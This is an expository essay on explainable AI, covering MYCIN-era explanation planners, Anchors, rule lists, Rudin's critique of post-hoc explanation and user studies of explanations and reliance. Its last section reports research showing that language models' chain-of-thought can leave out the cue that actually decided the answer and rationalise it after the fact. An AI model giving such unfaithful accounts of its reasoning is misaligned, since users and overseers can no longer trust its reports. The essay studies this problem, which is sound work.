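  - **Goal: persuade the user.** Show how the replacement makes the program easier to maintain.
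    - **Goal: the user knows the relevant difference.** Explain that `setf` can assign a value to any generalized variable, but `setq` only to a simple variable.
      - **Goal: the user knows what a generalized variable is.** Define it as a storage location that an accessor function can name.

The commands differ in many ways, but the planner mentions only the difference that affects maintenance. This is a form of causal selection guided by the user's goal. The planner adds the definition because its record of the user's knowledge indicates that the term is new to them.

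The user reads the explanation and asks what a generalized variable is. The planner turns the question into a goal, searches the stored plan, and finds that it has already tried to achieve it with a definition. The definition must have failed, so the planner switches strategy and gives examples, such as an element of an array or one half of a LISP pair. A system that had stored only the text of its explanation would probably have repeated the definition.

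MYCIN's history tree recorded the program's reasoning but not its explanations. Moore and Swartout's system also recorded why it included each part of an explanation, so it could respond to a question about one sentence without restarting the explanation.

The plan also stored the assumptions the planner had made about the user and the strategies it had considered but not used. Moore and Paris didn't expect the program's picture of the user to be complete, so the planner preferred strategies that needed no assumptions. If it was wrong about a user, the planner could try a different kind of explanation. This is an advantage over Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, where a user with the wrong rating could only ask for more detail or change the rating.

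Moore and Paris (1991) report in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that they derived the strategies from naturally occurring explanations, not from intuition alone. Studies of real conversations with advisers had also shown that people often don't understand the first explanation and ask follow-up questions. The project did much of what Miller later recommended, although its evidence came from watching people explain things rather than from theories in social psychology.

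Moore and Paris also required explanations to be faithful. The system had to produce its text from the same knowledge it used to solve problems, not from text a programmer had written in advance. The planner could choose what to mention and how to present it, but it took its facts from the expert system.

The published examples show that the planner could respond sensibly to a follow-up question, but they don't show that users learned more from it than from a rule trace. In 1989 Moore and Paris expected to evaluate it in two expert systems that were going into use. Two years later, they reported reusing many of its strategies in other fields, including diagnosing faults in a space station and treating patients in cardiac intensive care. They still had basic questions about dialogue, such as whether a program should forget parts of a conversation, and whether it should plan and revise a whole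 explanation before displaying it or plan a little at a time and respond to the user.

### Explaining to someone who disagrees

The planner treated a follow-up question as a sign that the user hadn't understood, but a physician may understand and still think the program is wrong. Antaki and Leudar illustrate the difference with the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation if the listener already believes that the water is hot, and an argument that it must be hot if they doubt it.

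Antaki and Leudar found that most of the statements in people's explanations served to back up a claim, for instance by showing that a supposed cause had really occurred. This part of the research on conversation is fairly favourable to MYCIN, whose HOW command did exactly this. An explanation that selected one interesting cause would be shorter, but it would give a sceptical physician less to examine.

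The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed formal rules for explanatory dialogues in which either side can challenge the other. These dialogues have opening, exploration and closing stages. In the closing stage, the explainer can test the listener's understanding by asking a new question, since people can repeat an explanation without being able to use it. Walton also included a stopping rule, because a listener could otherwise keep asking for explanations indefinitely. Arioua and Croitoru later turned his rules into a more formal model, which tracks what each side has committed to and already understands, and allows the dialogue to move from explanation to argument and back.

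Cawsey's EDGE put some of this into practice. It asked users whether they knew a term, treated requests for clarification as further evidence of what they knew, and inferred from this what else they probably knew. Such questions suit a tutor better than an adviser. A physician with a sick patient would presumably not want to be quizzed, and Moore and Paris left such questions out of their planner.

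More recently, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a method that compares a program's model of a planning problem with the user's model and looks for a small set of changes that would reconcile them. If a user objects to a plan because they are wrong about one fact, the program can correct that fact without describing its whole plan. Miller describes the work as preliminary. The method also needs a model of what the user believes, which is much harder to obtain than a rating from 1 to 10.

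How people respond also depends on who they think is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident that came either from a neutral bystander or from one of the drivers. Some accounts mentioned false details as if they were already known. Although participants had seen the correct facts for themselves, they later recalled the false details as facts when the account came from the bystander, but not when it came from the driver.

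Users could see a program as either a biased or a neutral witness. Miller expects sceptical users to treat its explanations as biased, because they know the explanations are meant to win their trust. Users who see the program as neutral may trust it too readily. For example, a physician who trusted MYCIN's list of established findings had little reason to type HOW and discover that one of them was uncertain.

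## Rules as explanations of machine-learning models

Moore and Swartout's planner took its facts from an expert system that already stored them in readable form. A model that has learned from data, such as a neural network, seldom stores facts this way, so anyone explaining it with rules must get them from somewhere else.

Researchers were working on rule-based explanations of machine-learning models long before the term XAI existed. According to Martens and colleagues, Michalski proposed in the 1980s that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik published a method for extracting decision trees from trained neural networks. Developers now have two main options. They can use a short set of rules learned from the data as the model, or they can train a more complicated model and then search for rules that describe its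 behaviour, which is called post-hoc explanation.

RULE009 was part of MYCIN's computation, so deleting it would have removed some of the program's evidence for *Neisseria*. Deleting a rule from a model made of learned rules would also change the model's answers. Deleting a post-hoc rule does not change the model's answers, because the model never used it. A post-hoc rule is a claim about the model's results, and it can be wrong.

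### How Anchors finds a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method for explaining single predictions with post-hoc rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets. When those conditions hold, the model almost always makes the same prediction, regardless of the rest of the input. The paper's main example is a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

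To test a possible rule, the program keeps the words in the rule, replaces others with random words of the same grammatical type, and runs the model on the altered reviews. It estimates two quantities:

precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *A*)

coverage(*A*) = P(*z* satisfies *A*)

Here *x* is the original review, *z* is an altered one, *f* is the model and *A* is the rule. Precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. If several rules qualify, the program selects the one with the greatest coverage.

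Suppose, with invented figures, that the program has 1,000 altered reviews.

| Words in the rule | Reviews it applies to | Of these, classified as positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| bad | 250 | 110 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| not, bad | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| movie, not, bad | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.04 |

Neither "not" nor "bad" is enough alone. The last two rules both reach 0.95, and the program chooses "not, bad" because it applies to more reviews.

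There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the program starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It runs the model most often on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Since it works from samples, it can establish with high confidence, but not certainty, that an anchor meets the threshold.

Anchors can reveal faults that a correct answer would hide. One of the models answered questions about a photograph of a dog. When asked what animal the picture featured, it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured. However, the anchor doesn't explain how the model came to have this fault.

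Some predictions have no useful anchor. A model gave a 57 per cent probability that a certain man earned more than $50,000 a year, so almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor contained nine of the twelve facts in the record, so it was accurate but applied to hardly anyone else. Another limitation, according to the Alan Turing Institute, is that the method has to divide continuous quantities into ranges. An anchor for a bad loan may therefore specify a credit score of 649 or less because the program happened to divide the scores there, and the model may treat 649 and 650 almost alike.

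The software also departs from the definition. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default version for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation. Shorter anchors usually apply more widely, but an anchor with one rare word can apply to fewer reviews than an anchor with two common words.

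Recent papers treat Anchors as an established method and try to speed it up or combine it with others. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the aim of finding the widest rule that is precise enough, but saves time by reusing and adapting rules found earlier. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) converts anchors into scores for individual features so that they can be compared with other methods. A feature's score is 1 minus the share of the data that falls within the anchor's range for it. If 30 per cent of people are in the anchor's age range, age scores 0.7. However, separate scores for "not" and "bad" can't show, as an anchor can, that the prediction depends on the two words appearing together.

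Precision and coverage can be measured in the same way wherever a rule came from. If a language model writes an if-then rule to explain its own answer, the rule may be fluent but inaccurate. A tester can check it by keeping the rule's conditions, varying the rest of the input and counting how often the answer stays the same.

### What students could predict from an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. They compared anchors with LIME, their own earlier method, which gives each feature a weight for or against the prediction. In one task, a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and in another, whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. The students first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and later a second. At each stage, they tried to predict the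 model's output for ten new cases, answering only when they were very confident and otherwise choosing "I don't know".

The table shows how often they answered and how often those answers were right, in per cent.

| | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 98.1 |
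| One anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Two anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 45.4 | 95.8 |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered, but they answered much less often. For income, multiplying the share of cases they answered by their accuracy on those cases gives a rough estimate of the effect. With one anchor, they predicted about 43 per cent of all cases correctly and none wrongly. Without an explanation, they predicted about 44 per cent correctly and 36 per cent wrongly. The anchor didn't help them predict more cases correctly, but it seems to have helped them recognize the cases where they didn't know.

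The headline result understates LIME's performance on the rearrest model, where students were as accurate with one LIME explanation as with one anchor and answered more than twice as many cases. But LIME's results were less consistent, and a second explanation reduced accuracy on that task to 72.9 per cent. In a third task, which involved questions about two photographs, the answers students gave were right 93 and 99 per cent of the time with anchors, compared with 58 and 76 per cent with LIME. Anchors were also quicker to use, and 21 of the 26 students preferred them.

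The study measured insight, but the students were trained in the subject, and they were asked to predict the model's output rather than judge whether it was correct.

### Rule lists and decision sets

A rule list is a model that consists of if-then rules in a fixed order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida:

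1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the whole model. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

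The number *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin complains that older methods, which add rules one at a time and then prune them, may produce 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the possibilities.

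Order matters in a rule list because each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. In a decision set, the reader can look for the rule that fits the case and ignore the rest. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists.

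Lage and colleagues then examined what makes a decision set hard to use. They gave participants invented rules about the food and medicine that suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the facts would affect it. The number of newly defined concepts in the rules affected performance more than the number of times a term was repeated. MYCIN's "compromised host" is one such concept. It shortens the rules that use it, and Clancey valued such concepts for connecting rules, but readers have to learn each one.

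A learned rule list is as faithful as MYCIN's rules, and easier to inspect because the whole model fits on a few lines. But like the tetracycline rule, it includes no reason, in this case for treating men aged 18 to 20 separately. Clancey could ask the physicians who had written MYCIN's rules for their reasons, but nobody wrote this rule, so any reason for it has to come from further research.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

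Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models like this one instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and prior offences, although many researchers assume that an interpretable model must perform worse. The Florida rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use, although COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person.

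The rest of the argument is that post-hoc explanations leave things out or get them wrong. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement on predictions wouldn't show that the explanation used the same features. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would then hear that the prediction depended on his being black, though the original model never used race.

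A transparent model also lets people see what it ignores. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also lead to errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of 130-question forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin therefore considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

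The Florida comparison with COMPAS shows that a simple public model can replace a secret one, but not that a rule list can replace a neural network that reads X-rays. This is because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Ribeiro and colleagues think almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for images or text, because they have too many features. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

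The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a second model meant to imitate the first everywhere. An anchor only describes what the model outputs when certain conditions hold, and this description can be true even though it leaves out most of the model. Anchors should also be less prone to the mistake about race, because the program fixes a condition, varies everything else and runs the original model. If it varies the other facts without regard to race, a condition on race can't improve the precision of a rule for a model that ignores race. An anchor still wouldn't show how a model that does use race uses it.

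*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to Rudin and other critics that an explanation can help without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those explanations. The paper cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. The radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule incorrect ones, as warranted trust requires. In another study by Wang and Yin, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

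These results count against the view that post-hoc explanations are useless, but they don't resolve Rudin's question of why anyone should accept an approximation when an equally accurate transparent model exists. Rudin's argument is strong for data in tables, where such models often exist. For X-rays, the choice may be between a black box with a partial explanation and one with none, so the evidence from radiologists is more relevant. Rudin comes close to conceding that a partial explanation can help when describing a network that had picked up the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the equipment used, not disease. An interpretable model would have exposed the problem, Rudin writes, "or even an explainable model". Hatherley and colleagues are less confident, and accept that post-hoc explanations can't reliably detect such false clues.

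### Rules, examples and insulin advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules directly with another kind of explanation. Their participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and used a fictitious system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group received rules, one received examples and one received no explanation.

Both kinds of explanation were contrastive. In the researchers' illustration, the rule-based explanation is that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The example-based explanation consists of a similar day when a lower dose proved correct and a hotter day when a normal dose did. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiments tested favourable versions of the two styles, not the output of any particular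 method.

The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. Each situation listed three facts, such as planned exercise and hours of sleep. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones without the system's advice. For each, they predicted the advice and picked the fact that would decide it.

| Measure of understanding | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the deciding fact | Rules better than examples and than no explanation (p < 0.001 for both) |
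| Predicting the advice | No significant difference (p = 0.264) |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding | Rules higher than no explanation (p = 0.001), but not significantly higher than examples (p = 0.072) |

People who had read rules were better at identifying the deciding fact and felt they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. How well people thought they understood the system did not correlate significantly with their results on either test. The situations may have been too easy to show a difference in prediction, since people without explanations already identified the deciding fact nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. Several participants said they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations and wanted to know why a rule held. Clancey had found the same gap when he tried to teach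 students with MYCIN's rules.

Students did learn to predict models from anchors, which may be partly because their test let them decline to answer. Much of their accuracy came from doing so. The insulin task required a prediction every time, so knowing the limits of a rule helped less.

Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, which measured persuasion and performance. The system was now right only two-thirds of the time. Participants learned this from feedback during 18 practice decisions, then made 30 more with its advice. Those without explanations followed the advice less often than those with rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001). The rule and example groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed the advice (p = 0.068), and the three groups didn't differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made (p = 0.192).

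The result for rules is fragile, since the researchers report that it changed when they excluded one person in the rules group who had followed only a third of the advice. The effect of examples on persuasion is much clearer.

van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow advice "even when incorrect". They don't report separately how often each group followed wrong advice, so this is an inference from the totals. The arithmetic gives it some support. There were only two doses to choose from, so accepting one more piece of right advice added a correct decision and accepting one more piece of wrong advice removed one. Suppose explanations led someone to follow six more pieces of advice without changing their number of correct decisions. Three of the six must have been right and three wrong. Correct decisions did rise slightly with explanations, though not significantly,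 so the true share of wrong advice was probably somewhat below half. With groups of 15, the experiment can't settle how far below.

The participants were healthy volunteers and the system was imaginary, so the results are weak evidence of how patients would behave. But they do suggest that a contrastive rule can make people agree with the system more and feel better informed without helping them make better decisions.

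### What the new methods took from human explanation

Anchors and rule lists both favour short explanations, which suits Miller's finding that people expect an explainer to pick out one or two causes. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, looks for the shortest precise rule and uses its length as a measure of the reader's effort. CORELS, which learns rule lists, penalises each rule in the list. But people choose causes partly for being abnormal, which neither method considers. An anchor may consist of ordinary facts, such as being unmarried and having no income from investments.

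Contrast is less common. An anchor identifies what keeps a prediction the same, which is almost the reverse of what would have made it different. If "not" or "bad" is missing from a review, the anchor gives no information about what the model will predict. Readers can find a contrastive answer in a rule list, but they have to work it out themselves. The Florida list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but would have predicted no arrest if he had been 21. The insulin explanations did make the contrast for the reader, but the researchers had avoided the difficulty of choosing a foil, because with two possible doses there was only one.

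The evidence that contrast helps is also mixed. Van der Waa and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people understood a system better when the rules explained why it did something than when the rules explained why it hadn't done something else.

Neither method takes part in a dialogue or adapts to its user. Ribeiro and colleagues can select a set of anchors that together cover as much of a model's behaviour as possible, and in a simulation ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the rearrest cases. But the selection depends on the data, so a judge, a defendant and a programmer all get the same anchors. A physician who doubted one of MYCIN's findings could type HOW to see where it came from. An anchor is based only on the samples, so a user who asks why "not bad" makes a review positive can learn only that it nearly always does.

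## Convincing explanations and faithful ones

In the insulin experiment, contrastive rules persuaded people without significantly improving their decisions. This supports an objection to Miller's whole standard, because the way people explain things to one another includes their biases. According to the research Miller reviews, people tend to prefer an explanation with one disease to an explanation with two, even when two are more likely, and they like to trace an accident to somebody's deliberate act. Explanations designed to suit these habits may satisfy users while giving them the wrong idea of how the program works.

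### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers who explain language-processing programs often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the program reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. If a developer trains one program on human-written examples to explain another's decisions, its explanations will probably resemble human ones but may not be faithful. MYCIN's rule displays, by contrast, were faithful but could seem odd to a physician.

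Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge believes it reflects the model's reasoning, because a judge with no explanation would at least know that the model's reasons were unknown.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly determined its decision about a text. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right decisions and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the program's reasoning. Similarly, the radiologists who found more lesions with highlighted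 X-rays showed that the highlights were useful, but not that they were faithful.

Asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. The studies of people that Miller and his coauthors looked for in their 2017 survey can show whether an explanation is clear or useful, but a false explanation could pass them.

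Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model instead. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing them.

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. | Use the explanation as a model and count how often it agrees with the original. | Rudin's example of a rule about race shows that a model can imitate another while using different features. |
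| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. | Change the input slightly and check that the explanation stays much the same. | One failure can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would take an enormous number of cases. |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. | Erase the parts ranked as most important and see whether the prediction changes. | In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other. |

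Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation that simplifies a model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that a method can be judged faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. They hold models that developers call interpretable to the same standard. For example, some neural networks have attention mechanisms, which give each input word a weight, and researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

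### Choosing among true causes

Miller has a good reply to the objection. His criteria are for choosing which true causes to mention and how to present them, and they don't permit false ones. The first condition in his formal definition is that whatever an explanation cites must be a partial cause of the outcome, which rules out invented reasons. Grice's maxims also require speakers to say only what they believe. Moore and Paris's planner showed that a program can adapt its explanations to its user while keeping to the facts it reasons with.

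The reply doesn't cover Miller's suggestion of a separate, approximate model for explanation, which could cite a cause that the program never used.

A selection of true causes can also mislead. Martens and colleagues list seven faults that an explanation can have and illustrate each with a bank's credit decision.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use. |
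| Irrelevant | It lists every feature, although most had no effect on this applicant. |
| Unstable | The same method, run twice, gives two different sets of important features. |
| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical background receives a numerical score for each feature. |
| Revealing | It gives away the bank's income threshold. |
| Unnecessary | It lists 100 features, when the applicant needed only to hear that $200 more income would have been enough. |
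| Cherry-picked | It mentions income but deliberately omits gender, which also made a difference. |

Miller's criteria help with several of these problems. A designer who selects causes for a particular listener will avoid irrelevant and incoherent explanations. But cherry-picking is also a kind of selection, so these criteria may not prevent it, and every statement in a cherry-picked explanation may be true.

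In another of their examples, a self-driving car has an accident, and the manufacturer blames the road's condition or human error without mentioning that the car braked late. All three may be real causes. The psychology that Miller reviews wouldn't help the public notice the omission. Bad roads and late braking are both abnormal, and because people favour causes that somebody controlled, they may find human error the most satisfying explanation.

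Miller could answer that the manufacturer has broken Grice's maxim of quantity by withholding something its listeners need. This is true, but the listeners can't tell, because an omission looks the same whether the speaker is being brief or hiding something. Grice's theory also explains why the omission misleads them. Rejected applicants who hear only about their income will assume that the bank has told them what mattered, and will wrongly conclude from true statements that gender didn't.

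So the reply must also require that the selection leave the listener with a correct idea of what the outcome depended on. Researchers can test this by having people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone. The test has to include cases that vary what the explanation left out. For example, applicants told only about income would wrongly predict that the bank would also refuse an otherwise identical application from a man.

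People can also misread an explanation that wasn't meant to mislead. Martens and colleagues describe a model that predicts a defendant has a low risk of reoffending. The judge reads that the most important features in the prediction were the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record, and throws out a plea agreement. In the reverse case, a credit officer who can't make sense of scores for 20 features ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Both cases are imaginary, so they illustrate how explanations can do harm but give no evidence of how often this happens.

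### When the advice is wrong

The objection would matter less if users could tell when an explanation supported a bad decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people do this, in experiments with 1,626 users. They had noticed that in earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. In such a study, explanations can improve people's results simply by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

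Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions right. On the reviews, participants were told after each decision whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

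Every group that had help saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the basic explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the law school questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer. The researchers had found no automatic method that could produce reasonable arguments, so they took them from a preparation book and wrote their own for the wrong answers. The arguments were therefore plausible but had no connection to the AI's reasoning.

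On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. For beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent on their own, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the highlighted words.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer and law school tasks, but improved accuracy on book reviews by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

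In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied the explanations that language models attach to their answers. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw responses from "Theta", an imaginary model. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. The table gives percentages, and its last column averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected.

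| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants found the wrong answers more believable from the start. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, so people's decisions improved slightly overall. But explanations also made people more confident, both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. For wrong answers, they reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 per cent. Miller wants explanations to be part of a dialogue, and a satisfying explanation may end that dialogue too early.

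Sources worked better, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Contradictions within an explanation also helped. Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent. Removing the contradictions without correcting the answers would make the explanations more plausible and lead users to accept more wrong answers. MYCIN's builders refused to tidy their program's explanations for a similar reason.

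Other studies have found no harm, or some benefit. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses by a language model didn't significantly change people's accuracy or over-reliance when they predicted incomes and rearrests with an AI model's help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations were associated with more accurate decisions when laypeople interpreted radiology reports. A review of medical research, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But it also found cases where explanations increased acceptance of bad advice, and clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong.

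The results may depend partly on whether people find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies of people who received advice from AI. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone in studies that provided both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but worse than the better of the two in studies that provided explanations without feedback. The studies may have differed in other ways, so the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, participants who received feedback outperformed the AI, but they did just as well without explanations.

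### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can appear to meet most of Miller's criteria. It can explain why it chose one answer rather than another, keep to one or two causes, adjust to what the reader knows and respond to follow-up questions. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Like a rule trace, a chain of thought lists steps in English that lead to a conclusion, but it is produced differently.

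| | MYCIN's rule trace | A language model's stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text comes from | A translation of the rules that ran | The model generates it, just as it generates the answer |
| Can it cite a reason that played no part? | No | Yes |
| What it can leave out | Anything not in the rules, such as why their conditions are in a certain order | Potentially anything, including what decided the answer |
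| How it reads | Stiff, and the same for every user | Fluent and conversational |

A chain of thought can still influence the answer, because the model uses its earlier text as it writes. Researchers can test how much it matters by changing it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted errors and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same when the steps change, it probably didn't depend on them. Deleting a rule from MYCIN would be a similar test.

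Researchers can also add a cue to the question. Suppose a model answers A to a history question, but answers B when the researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. If its reasoning supports B with historical facts and never mentions the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can rationalise answers in this way when the answers come from superficial cues in the question. A 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, describes the same problem in reasoning models, which are newer language models that generate a long chain of thought before answering.

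The professor's opinion is also the contrastive cause, because it explains why the model answered B rather than A when the historical facts were the same both times. The fluent explanation therefore fails Miller's first criterion as well as the test of faithfulness. A reader can't discover this from the second answer alone, because finding the difference requires running the model twice.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the problem also occurs on standard test questions, without planted cues. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For instance, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to think at length were generally more faithful,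 but not entirely faithful.

The extent of the problem is still uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. But that test used only one type of cue, and all three models are now old. Other research in the review suggests that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, and that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that measuring faithfulness remains an open problem because the tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg made much the same point in 2020.

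Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how stated reasoning affects readers. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument in mathematics or science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems from an engineering entrance exam with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether each answer was right. Four of the eight answers were right. The table gives the results, in per cent, for five groups of 25 people.

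| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

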